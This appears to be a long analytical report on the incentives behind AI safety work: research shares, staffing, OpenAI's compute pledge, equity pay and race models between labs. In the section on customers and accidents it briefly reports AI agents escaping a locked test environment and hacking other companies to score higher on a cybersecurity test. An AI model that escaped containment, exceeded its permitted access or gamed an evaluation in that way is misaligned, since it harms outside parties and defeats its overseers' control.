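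### Safety's share of papers

The most cited estimate is that about 2% of AI research is about safety. It comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that uses a machine-learning model to identify safety articles in English-language AI research. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimated that researchers released about 45,000 safety articles between 2018 and 2023. Output grew by 312% over that period, but AI research as a whole also grew.

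ETO's newer data imply a share closer to 3%. ETO's *AI safety* pages list 11,829 safety articles from American organisations between 2019 and 2024, or 21% of the total, so the total is about 56,000. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* counts nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine, roughly 10% of AI research, which implies about two million AI articles. Safety articles are therefore about 2.8% of AI research. The increase from 2% may not be real, because these figures are rounded and ETO has changed how it classifies research.

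ETO deliberately defines AI safety research broadly, as work on making AI systems do their intended job in the real world with few harmful side effects. The definition covers alignment, explanations of a model's decisions, resistance to unusual inputs, and bias, such as a study of why a credit-scoring system rejects too many women. It leaves out most work on privacy, and papers on public policy, such as a proposal for an international treaty on AI, rarely qualify. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* notes that extending "safety" beyond existential risk has pleased some people in the field and annoyed others.

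The choice of papers can affect safety's measured share more than the definition of safety does. At three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS), safety's share of accepted papers rose from 1.0% in 2022 to 4.2% in 2024 and 8.3% in 2026, before that year's NeurIPS. A language model sorted these papers by title and abstract, using a definition that centred on advanced AI and misalignment and excluded fairness and general reliability. Despite this narrower definition, the share is higher than ETO's because these conferences attract many of the people who develop general-purpose models, while ETO's two million articles include many on subjects such as reading medical scans.

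Among the conference papers, the share that counts as safety work still depends heavily on the definition. Safety accounts for 4.2% of the 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 to 2026. The share falls to 3.0% without interpretability, the study of how models work inside, and to 0.6% if only scalable oversight, tests for dangerous abilities, monitoring, deception and control count. People can cite 0.6% as evidence that the field neglects safety, or 8.3% as evidence that it has started to take safety seriously.

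### Staff, companies and money

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of about 600 people worked full-time on technical safety research in 2025, and another 500 on governance, policy and advocacy. In 2022 the figures were about 300 and 100. The estimate comes from a list of organisations and their websites. It includes 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI.

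These figures are rough. The list includes the organisation Apart Research twice. A reader who worked at a Cambridge research centre thought perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff did relevant work. Another reader made the more serious complaint that the estimate measures employment at organisations known for AI safety, and so leaves out many academics who work on the same problems.

ETO's count suggests that the figure of 600 full-time staff leaves out many people who do safety work. ETO counted 56,000 safety articles over six years, or more than 9,000 a year, so 600 people would each have to write about 15 a year. Most of the authors must do some safety work, broadly defined, as part of another job. In the 2019 survey, 15% of respondents said they were "very familiar" with AI safety, which Zhang and colleagues explained as having worked on the topic. Only 3% had never come across it,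 although many respondents might not have known Field's more specialised terms. By contrast, the 600 full-time staff equal only about 0.4% of the 165,226 authors in the archive from which O'Donovan and colleagues drew their sample.

Counts of published papers are a poor measure of how much safety work companies do. From 2019 to 2024, ETO credits Google with 363 safety articles, Microsoft with 326 and IBM with 241. The German engineering company Bosch is eighth with 93, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is in the top ten. ETO rightly counts research on whether AI works reliably in machines, which Bosch has good reason to study. OpenAI and Anthropic publish much of their safety work on their own websites, in system cards and research posts. Any company can also keep its work private to protect trade secrets or avoid helping attackers.

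Spending is even harder to measure, because frontier companies don't usually separate safety from their other research costs. As a rough estimate, 600 technical staff at $500,000 each would cost $300 million a year, in the same range as developing one leading AI system from scratch. This estimate leaves out the computing power for experiments on large models, which could easily cost more than the researchers.

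### OpenAI's 20% promise

In July 2023 OpenAI made the best-known promise by a company about safety resources. It said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to aligning AI much smarter than humans. A new "superalignment" team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the alignment researcher Jan Leike, aimed to solve the main technical problems within four years.

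The last three words made the promise smaller than it sounded. Suppose OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, from 1 unit in the first year to 8 in the fourth, for a total of 15. Using 20% of the original unit in each of the four years would come to 0.8 units, or about 5% of the total. OpenAI also did not say how much the team would receive in any particular year.

Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. A few days later Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips.

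OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied to Leike that the company had "a lot more to do". In August 2024 he described the commitment as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts "across the entire company". This differs from the original promise because it could include testing models before release and building filters against misuse, much of which OpenAI would have to do anyway to sell its products.

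Fortune's sources were anonymous, but Leike publicly complained of the same shortage. OpenAI could in principle have provided most of the computing power later in the four years, though it is unlikely to have planned this, since it disbanded the team after ten months.

### What the mismatch can show

Zhang and colleagues asked whether safety should have a higher priority than it had, not how much higher. Some of the 68% who said it should might have been satisfied if the share of papers on safety had gone from 1% to 3%. Most doctors would probably like their countries to prepare better for pandemics, but that doesn't mean most doctors should become virologists. Similarly, the difference between the 68% and the 3% or 8% of papers on safety doesn't show that the field has failed.

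The 68% figure is from 2019, when safety made up about 0.3% of papers at the three conferences. By 2026 the share was more than 25 times as large. The field has moved in the direction most of those researchers wanted, though nobody knows whether it has moved far enough for them.

Researchers may also think other people should solve the problems they worry about. Someone who most fears malicious use might look to the police or regulators. O'Donovan and colleagues see signs of this division of labour, with scientists responsible for research and society responsible for how people use it. But two thirds of their respondents agreed that the creators of AI systems should be responsible for the systems' effects, so this can't be the whole explanation.

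The surveys make it unlikely that researchers neglect safety because they are hostile to it. To find out whether they do little safety work because they give it low priority, someone would have to ask them how they would divide a fixed budget between safety and other work, then compare their answers with how they spend their own time. If they wanted to do much more safety work than they did, it would be worth finding out what prevented them.

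The superalignment team's experience comes closer to such a test than any of the surveys. Its members knew the literature and had chosen to work on alignment, so neither ignorance nor disagreement can explain why they had trouble getting the computing power their employer had publicly promised them. The employer decided each month who got the chips.

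## What individual researchers are rewarded for

AI researchers have several duties, and their employers notice some more than others. An engineer can point to a shipped feature at the next performance review but has little to show for preventing a failure, because nothing happened. A researcher can therefore know the safety literature, agree with it and still spend nearly all their time on other work, even though nobody has forbidden them to work on safety.

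### Two tasks and one worker

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, analysed the economics of this problem. One of their examples was a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. When a job has several tasks, incentive pay makes people work harder, but it also directs their attention towards the tasks that earn it.

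In the simplest version of the model, a worker divides effort between two tasks. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a rate *f* for each hour's worth of measured output on the first task, say shipping features, and a rate *s* on the second, say safety. An hour of work takes the same effort on either task. The worker keeps adding hours until the effort of another hour outweighs the pay, and spends each hour on the task that pays more, so they do both tasks only if *f* equals *s*. If the employer can't measure safety, *s* is zero. An employer who wants both tasks done must then set *f* to zero too, so the best contract is a fixed wage.

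Holmstrom and Milgrom proved this for a case in which the job is worthless without the unmeasured task. They used the result to explain why homeowners seldom offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays are common and unpleasant. A builder with such a bonus would take less care over details that the homeowner can't easily check.

The model also allows for people who like their work. Up to some limit, they will work without a bonus and don't mind which task they do, so they follow the employer's wishes. A small addition to the model can represent a researcher who cares about safety and therefore prefers some tasks to others.

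Suppose an engineer has ten extra hours this week. An hour on features is worth 10 to them, counting money, praise and better chances of promotion. The employer doesn't reward safety work, but the engineer's own concern makes an hour of it worth 4. Ten hours on features are worth 100, an even split 70, and ten hours on safety 40. The engineer therefore spends all ten hours on features, just as they would if they had no concern for safety.

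Most people probably don't value every hour of safety work equally. The first two hours might be worth 12 each, because they cover a fault that would keep the engineer awake at night, and later hours only 4 each. The engineer would then do two hours and stop. This seems more realistic, and it explains why someone who cares about safety might do a little of it.

### Changing the rewards

The employer could weaken the bonus. If the reward for features fell from 10 to 4, the engineer would be indifferent between the tasks and would probably do what a manager asked. If it fell to 3, the engineer would spend all ten hours on safety, which the employer may not want either. People may also do less work in total when bonuses are weaker.

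Removing the competing task has a similar effect. If engineers are not allowed to ship features in the week before a release, they can spend that time testing without giving up rewarded work. Holmstrom and Milgrom regard such restrictions as a substitute for bonuses when performance is hard to measure.

Another option is to create separate jobs. Under the model, it is better to give the most easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another, with weak ones. Frontier companies do this when they set up safety teams. These jobs are paid and sought after, so a researcher who wants to work on safety full-time does not have to do it as an unrewarded extra. But engineers outside the safety team still make decisions that affect safety, such as whether to investigate an odd result. The safety team also depends on other people for computing power, as OpenAI's superalignment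 team discovered.

The employer could also try to measure safety and pay for it. In the example, a reward of 7 per hour would bring safety work to 11, above feature work. This works only if the measure is good. If the employer counts the tests an engineer writes, it may get many easy tests that the model was always going to pass.

### Where the model fails

Sometimes building a system makes testing it easier, because an engineer who has just built it knows where it is likely to break. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that when one task makes the other easier, the employer should reward the measurable task more. Safety work that makes a product easier to sell also earns the usual rewards. The model applies best to work that customers never notice, such as checking for a rare kind of deception.

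A more serious limit is that the model assumes an employer who wants both tasks done but has trouble paying for one of them. A company might instead care more about launching early than about safety. Engineers on a fixed wage would then still work on features, because they would be free to do what the company wants. Better contracts can help only a company that already wants more safety than it is getting.

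The people in the model also can't change jobs. In practice, researchers who care most about safety can apply for safety posts, and employers can look for such researchers. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, writes that Anthropic has increasingly tried to hire people motivated by the work rather than the money. Someone whose concern for safety is worth 12 an hour to them will choose safety work even when feature work pays 10.

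Contempt for safety work doesn't seem to be common. Only 17% of Field's respondents agreed that "safety work often slows important progress and wastes time". On the five-point scale of agreement, people in industry averaged 1.86 and academics 2.29, but only about 14 respondents were from industry, so the difference could be due to chance. The statement combines two claims, so a respondent who thinks safety work slows progress but is worth the delay would probably disagree with it. The engineer in the example would also disagree with it, but would still work on features.

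### Credit for papers

Academics are rewarded for citations and papers at leading conferences rather than for shipping features. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2021), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues studied which qualities the field's most successful papers emphasised. They read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Across more than 3,500 sentences, they recorded every quality presented as desirable.

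| What the papers contained | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Performance presented as desirable | 96% |
| Generalisation (working on new data or tasks) | 89% |
| Building on past work | 88% |
| Quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Efficiency | 84% |
| Novelty | 77% |
| No mention of a need in society | 68% |
| No mention of possible negative effects | 98% |

Only one of the 100 papers discussed possible harms, and one more mentioned them. The share of papers with ties to companies, through funding or the authors' employers, nearly doubled to 79% between the two periods.

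These figures are dated, because all the papers came out before ChatGPT and before the conference rules that ask authors to consider social effects. The study also has no comparison group of rejected or little-cited papers, so it can't show that discussing harm kept anyone from being published. Some of the omissions are reasonable, since a proof about a general optimisation method may have no particular harm to discuss. But a doctoral student who read these papers to learn how to succeed would have concluded that performance mattered and that harm was for others to study.

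The emphasis on performance extends beyond famous papers. Jiang, August and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, used lists of words to classify 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. Researchers in AI subjects such as computer vision emphasised performance, generalisation and novelty, while those in older subjects such as operating systems emphasised efficiency and performance. Jiang and colleagues left the link between these values and citations or seniority for later work. Birhane and colleagues observe that universities and employers use acceptance at these conferences to judge researchers, but didn't follow anyone's career. Neither study can show whether a hiring or promotion committee would value a safety paper less than a paper on performance.

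*Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) found that papers on language model safety, excluding those that introduced a benchmark, were cited about 48 times on average. A few famous papers can greatly raise such an average, and there is no matching figure for capabilities papers. Even so, the average makes it hard to argue that academics have to give up recognition to work on safety.

Academic rewards may have more influence on which kind of safety work researchers choose. Of the 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025 in *Whose Safety?*, 93.8% relied on automated metrics, compared with 68.5% of papers on AI ethics. About 1% of the safety papers studied people, and 0.8% used evidence from systems in actual use. This is roughly what the multitask model would predict, since reviewers can easily judge a benchmark score. The pattern could also arise because machine-learning researchers learn to run benchmarks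 as students, and because few academics have access to companies' records of how their systems behave.

Research on AI security has a similar imbalance. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, classified the papers cited by 16 literature reviews and counted 644 on attacks and 518 on defences. An attack can be published if it works once, on one model, whereas reviewers expect a defence to withstand many attacks, including ones designed to defeat it, without making the model less useful. The attack papers came disproportionately from security and computer-vision conferences. Among the cited papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, defences slightly outnumbered attacks. Some of the imbalance may be sensible, because people have to find a weakness before they can repair it.

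### Pay and shares

The largest rewards at frontier companies now come from shares. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026, at $83 each. Its staff then held shares and options worth about $232 billion, according to Fore, or an average of roughly $44 million for each of its 5,300 employees.

Early employees with very large holdings pull this average up. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*, cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million each, and 600 of them more than $100 million. Since 2,800 is just over half the staff, the typical holding is probably closer to $10 million than to $44 million. Staff held about 1.8 billion options, which let them buy shares at an average price of $2.91. At a share price of $83, each option was worth about $80. Most of this wealth therefore comes from the company's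 growth since staff received their options, so it is weak evidence of how much Anthropic thought it had to offer when it hired them.

Staff at these companies had been able to sell some of their shares before any public listing. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out $14 billion by June 2026, according to Wilson's *AI liquidity* (2026). In August OpenAI bought back about $7 billion of shares from current and former staff at a valuation of $852 billion, up from $500 billion at a similar sale the previous October, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 (*传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元*, 2026). A listing makes selling easier and lets everyone see the share price daily. Anthropic's employees, apart from the founders, could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day and another 35% after the company reports its 2026 results, so many of them will have most of their wealth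 tied to the company for some time.

Shares could encourage caution as well as speed. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that people who own a business have more reason to look after its long-term value, and a disaster would hurt Anthropic's share price. But each employee owns very little of the company. A $44 million holding is about 0.003% of Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation in the offering. An engineer with that holding would save about $29,000 by preventing an accident that would have cost the company $1 billion, and would lose the same amount by causing a delay that cost it $1 billion.

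Owning shares probably encourages speed more than caution, even though an equal gain from either would in principle be worth the same to a shareholder. Investors can see the revenue from a launch within months, but nobody can see the accident that a careful engineer prevented. Harm to people outside the company lowers the share price only if it has consequences for the company, such as a fine, a lawsuit or lost customers. Delays also affect colleagues. Staff together own around 15% of the company, so a delay that cost it $1 billion would cost them about $155 million, which probably makes it harder to ask for two more weeks of testing.

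Wealth can also make people more independent. Someone with $10 million in the bank can risk annoying a manager or losing a job, so a stock market listing may free some employees to say what they think once they have sold enough shares.

Giving the money away doesn't remove the incentive. *Here's What Anthropic Employees Plan To Do With Their Wealth* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to donate 80% of their shares, and that some employees are considering donations worth millions. Someone who plans to donate $10 million of shares can donate $20 million if the price doubles, so they might want a successful launch for entirely unselfish reasons.

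Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special class of shares that gives employees votes on a few matters but no claim on profits. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of the board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Employees who cared about safety could use this power to defend it, but they would also gain from a higher share price, whereas the trustees have no financial interest in the company.

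### "If I don't build it, someone else will"

Many people who work on capabilities think that refusing would achieve nothing, because the company would hire someone else. This is partly true. A person's impact from taking a job is the difference between what they do in it and what the person hired instead would have done. If a hundred equally good engineers want one post, it makes very little difference if one of them turns it down.

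When an engineer refuses to do the work, though, the company usually loses some output even if it hires someone else. Suppose the engineer would do 10 units of work a month for two years, or 240 in total. If they refuse, the company takes three months to find a replacement, who does 9 units a month for the other 21 months, or 189 in total. The company loses 51 units, about a fifth of the original 240. It would lose much more if the engineer were a rare specialist who took a year to replace. The replacement has probably also left another job, so that employer loses some work too. If that employer is a rival AI company, the refusal slows the field by more than it slows the first company.

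The argument also weakens as more people consider it. One refusal in a thousand makes no visible difference to an industry, but if a third of qualified people refused, companies would have to hire less able staff, pay more or do less. Each engineer may be right that refusing would hardly matter, but that is partly because others have reached the same conclusion and taken the jobs.

Even if a researcher correctly predicts who would replace them, the work could still be wrong. A getaway driver isn't excused because the gang knew another driver. Many people think they are responsible for what they do as well as for the difference it makes to the outcome. Others think only the difference matters, so they give a lot of weight to a good estimate of how quickly the company would fill the post.

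A more attractive version of the argument, that it is better for a careful person to have the job than a careless one, is sometimes right. A careful engineer may report a fault that someone else would ignore, and that may take only a few minutes. But in the earlier example, an engineer whose concern for safety is worth 4 an hour and a replacement with no concern for it both spend all ten hours on features. The careful person improves the outcome only when they act differently from their replacement, and after a year in the job they should be able to name some occasions when they did.

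People who make these arguments aren't necessarily rationalising their pay. Those who think it would matter if they refused a job at a frontier company are more likely to refuse, so such a company would be full of people who sincerely believe they are replaceable even if money had never changed anyone's mind. Money probably does change some minds too, and it is very hard to tell from outside which has happened in a particular case.

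The same reasoning applies to safety jobs. If many people want a safety job, the next applicant would probably do it nearly as well, so the person who gets it adds less than their whole output. Someone who doubts that refusing a capabilities job would slow AI down should be equally doubtful about how much they would add in a popular safety job. Chief executives can also make the replaceability argument about rival companies that already have staff and chips.

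## Why competing companies hurry even when they see the danger

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition urging the US government to support an international framework for slowing AI development. They acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" kept any one company from slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories knew about the danger, but their companies' situation resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would be better off cooperating.

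### The race model

In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled *n* teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random ability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the AI first.

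Only the winner's safety level matters. If it is 0.7, the AI works with probability 70% and causes a disaster with probability 30%. μ represents how much ability counts compared with cutting corners. If μ is 10, a team that abandons all its precautions gains one point in a race where abilities differ by up to ten, so this will seldom change who wins.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for "enmity". If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins as long as the AI is safe. If *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

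In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. All the teams are then in the same position, so we can look for a safety level that no team would want to change if the others kept to it (a Nash equilibrium). At that level each team wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. This has two effects:

- The team's chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Its own victory has an expected value of *s*, and a rival's has an expected value of *s*(1 − *e*), so winning instead of losing is worth *se*. The team therefore gains ε*se*/μ.
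- The team might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*. In that case its AI is now less safe by ε, so the expected loss is ε/*n*.

At the equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so *se*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = μ/(*ne*). If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

With μ = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the probability of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, which raises the probability to 80%. If *e* falls to 0.5, two teams choose complete safety, but five teams choose 0.4 and still face a 60% chance of disaster.

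Two teams with *e* = 1 don't both stay completely safe, because either could gain by cutting its safety. If both stayed completely safe, each would win half the time and expect a value of 0.5. But if one cut its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning would rise to 59.5%, and it would expect 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. The other team would then have a reason to cut its own safety, and so on until both reached a safety level of 0.5. Each would then expect only 0.25, half of what it would expect if both stayed completely safe.

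### What awareness can change

Every team in this model knows the exact probability of disaster and wants to avoid one. A course on AI safety would therefore change nothing if it only taught them those probabilities.

Learning how bad a disaster would be could still help, because enmity (*e*) measures how bad losing to a rival is relative to a disaster. Suppose the teams value their own success at 10, a rival's at 5 and a disaster at 0. Losing costs them 5 of the 10 points between success and disaster, so *e* is 0.5. If they came to value a disaster at −40, losing would cost them 5 points out of 50, and *e* would fall to 0.1. Five teams would then choose complete safety. But they would all have to change their minds, and a company can't count on its rivals to do that.

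One careful team can make a large difference if it has only one rival. Armstrong and colleagues assume that all the teams choose their safety levels at once. If instead one of two teams, with μ = 1 and *e* = 1, publicly commits itself to complete safety and its rival believes it, the rival can take smaller risks and still have a good chance of winning. The rival's best choice is then a safety level of about 0.82. It wins two thirds of the time, and the probability of disaster is about 12%, compared with 50% when both teams choose at once. The committed team also benefits, with an expected value of 0.33 instead of 0.25, though it would do even better if it later broke its promise.

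With five teams, the same commitment lowers the probability of disaster only from 80% to about 75%. The careful team almost never wins, and the other four still race one another, choosing a safety level of about 0.25. Whether a single company should pause therefore depends heavily on how many others are close behind it.

### What companies know about their rivals

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take more risks when they know more about the teams' abilities. When each team knows only its own ability, weak teams know they can win only by cutting back on safety. A team with ability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1, where *n* is the number of teams and *e* is the enmity between them. With two teams and *e* = 1, a team with ability 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.1, and a team with ability 0.8 chooses 0.4.

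If all the teams know each other's abilities, the most able team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.1, it chooses a safety level of 0.1. If it were any more careful, the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking it. The table gives the probability of disaster when μ = 1.

| What the teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
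|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real teams knew almost nothing about how capable they or their rivals were, because nobody knew how hard it would be to build AI or which approach would work. Frontier companies now publish test scores with their models, so they know much more about how they compare.

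The result concerns companies' abilities, not their precautions, so it doesn't imply that they should keep everything secret. Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that agreements need. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a newer model in which hidden capabilities make it harder for companies to keep to a slower pace. That seems plausible, because a company that has slowed down needs a way to check that its rival has done the same.

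### Customers and accidents

AI companies earn money long before any race ends. *To regulate or not* (2019) models this as a market that companies share in each round in proportion to their speed. If customers discover that a company has skipped its precautions, the company earns nothing that round.

Suppose the market is worth 100 per round, precautions cost 10, and a careless company works 1.5 times as fast as a careful one. Two careful companies split the market and earn 40 each. If one becomes careless, it takes 60% of the market and spends nothing on precautions, so it earns 60, or nothing if customers find out. Staying careful therefore pays better if the chance of discovery is more than one third, though a large enough prize at the end of the race could still make carelessness more profitable.

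Customers will soon notice if a coding assistant deletes their files, but they are much less likely to notice that a model could help someone build a weapon, or that it misbehaves only when nobody is watching. So competition for customers probably makes AI products more reliable in ordinary use, but it gives companies little reason to prevent rare disasters.

Accidents can also set back the company responsible. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause training. A company that expects accidents to delay it like this has a selfish reason to be cautious.

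A disaster that would hurt the whole industry gives each company a weaker reason to be careful than one might expect. Suppose an accident would cost five companies $2 billion each, and one of them could prevent it by spending $3 billion. That would spare the industry $10 billion in losses, but only $2 billion of that would go to the company that paid, so it would be better off taking the risk. A company that mainly wants to beat its rivals might not even mind the damage to them.

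*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* separates competition from two other influences on a company's speed. One is discounting, which means giving less weight to future gains and losses than to present ones, and the other is that the company's risk-taking also endangers outsiders. Even a company with no rivals might therefore move faster than the public would like.

### When expectations decide the outcome

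In some newer models, companies may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which two companies choose between safe and unsafe development in every round. Safe development moves a company forward by 1 and unsafe development by 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each round. The company in the lead when it ends receives a prize. Unsafe choices add to a company's risk of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned but doesn't affect its rival.

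*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a similar game in which each company sticks to one choice throughout. Two safe companies can expect to earn 59 each. If one chooses unsafe development instead, it can expect 121.6 multiplied by its chance of avoiding a setback. With a 40% risk of a setback, that is about 73, so the company earns more by switching. With a 60% risk, it is about 49, so both companies stay safe.

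Suppose, however, that both companies are already unsafe and the risk is 60%. Each can expect to earn 27, but one that became safe on its own could expect only 5.4, so neither will want to switch. For risks between about 52% and 92%, two companies that are both safe or both unsafe will stay that way. In the experiment, falling behind pushed players towards unsafe development.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds something similar when a disaster would hit both companies. In its model, two companies continually choose how fast to go, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research gradually raises the safe level of ability. At intermediate levels of danger, there is one equilibrium in which both race and another in which both hold back. Greater danger, faster safety research and more patience all favour holding back, but even very fast safety research doesn't rule out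 a race. If the companies are already far beyond the safe level, they race even in the more careful equilibrium, presumably because safety research would take too long to catch up.

Awareness of the danger can make more difference in these models than in the one from 2013. If companies that were bound to race learn that the danger is greater than they thought, they may become able to hold back, though they would still need some reason to think their rivals would do the same.

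Talk of a race can help to create one. An executive who keeps hearing that a rival company will never slow down has good reason to hurry, even if the rival's executives would rather slow down and are hurrying only because they have heard the same about their competitor.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hopes that expectations can also push companies toward safety. In a "Race to the Top", companies copy one another's safety practices because good staff and customers want them. Amodei asks people who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. This is his own account, and he has an interest in the strategy, but the mechanism is believable because frontier companies compete hard for the same people.

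Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. If the best practices in the industry are still inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes, the improvement in safety does not justify the faster race. Mowshowitz also notes that, by Amodei's own account, a company can lead on safety from second place.

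### Does the winner take everything?

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the first AI would be so powerful that arriving second would be worth much less. The market for AI models has not worked like that so far. Several companies have kept releasing leading models, and Amodei says the American ones are rarely more than a few months apart.

Companies have less reason to take risks when the prize for winning is smaller. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) represents the size of the winner's advantage as *W*. A player who loses to a safe winner receives 1 − *W*, so *W* works much like enmity in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. The paper argues that countries could choose a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest. Companies could reduce *W* by promising to share their winnings, an idea that *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds to the Armstrong model.

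The advantage of being first may be growing, though. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for each day of human work. If AI systems eventually do most of the research, a company that is a few months ahead could use its better model to extend its lead. Being first hasn't been decisive with chatbots, but it could be with systems that improve themselves. Companies can have reason to hurry without being sure of this, if they think it likely enough that they don't want to be second.

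### OpenAI's clause about rivals

At least two frontier companies express concern about rivals in their safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It requires safeguards for models that could increase the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But if another developer releases a model with similarly dangerous abilities and weaker safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area.

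Before changing its own requirements, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has done this, publicly acknowledge the change, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and to share information that supports this claim.

The clause has a reasonable defence. If criminals can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's unprotected model, OpenAI prevents little harm by refusing them, and its strict safeguards may also block security staff who need the same help for defence. The promise of public acknowledgement is also valuable, because without the clause a company under pressure might quietly reinterpret its rules.

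Fortune (2025) reported that the clause had attracted criticism. One problem is that the clause ties OpenAI's minimum safeguards to the behaviour of a less careful company. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 90% of dangerous requests and a rival releases a similar model whose safeguards stop 50%. OpenAI could lower its own figure to 60% and still be more protective than the rival. If the rival then fell to 30%, OpenAI could lower its figure again, and each reduction might look small beside the danger the rival had already created. Armstrong and colleagues describe the same kind of process, in which every team repeatedly reduces its precautions slightly in response to the others.

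The defence is also much weaker for misaligned models than for misuse. An attacker who already has one unprotected model may gain little from another. But a rival's carelessness doesn't make OpenAI's model any less likely to escape control. If two companies each run a model with an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined risk is almost 2%. Yet the clause applies to all three areas, including AI self-improvement.

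OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the conditions. An internal group of its leaders makes a recommendation, senior management decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The internal group takes into account "the baseline risk from other deployments" when it considers whether the safeguards on any dangerous model are good enough. A rival's release can therefore influence an ordinary launch decision without OpenAI using the clause or making the public acknowledgement it requires. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

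### Anthropic's change of policy

In the 2023 version of its policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of dangerous ability, as GovAI explains. The promise did not depend on what other companies did. Anthropic dropped it in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations alone.

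It mainly cites the collective action problem, and adds that careful developers who paused alone would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic gave further reasons in an accompanying announcement. It had hoped that clear thresholds would help persuade other companies and governments to act, but its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed one. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which made it hard to argue that the risk was low but didn't prove it was high. Longer laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished.

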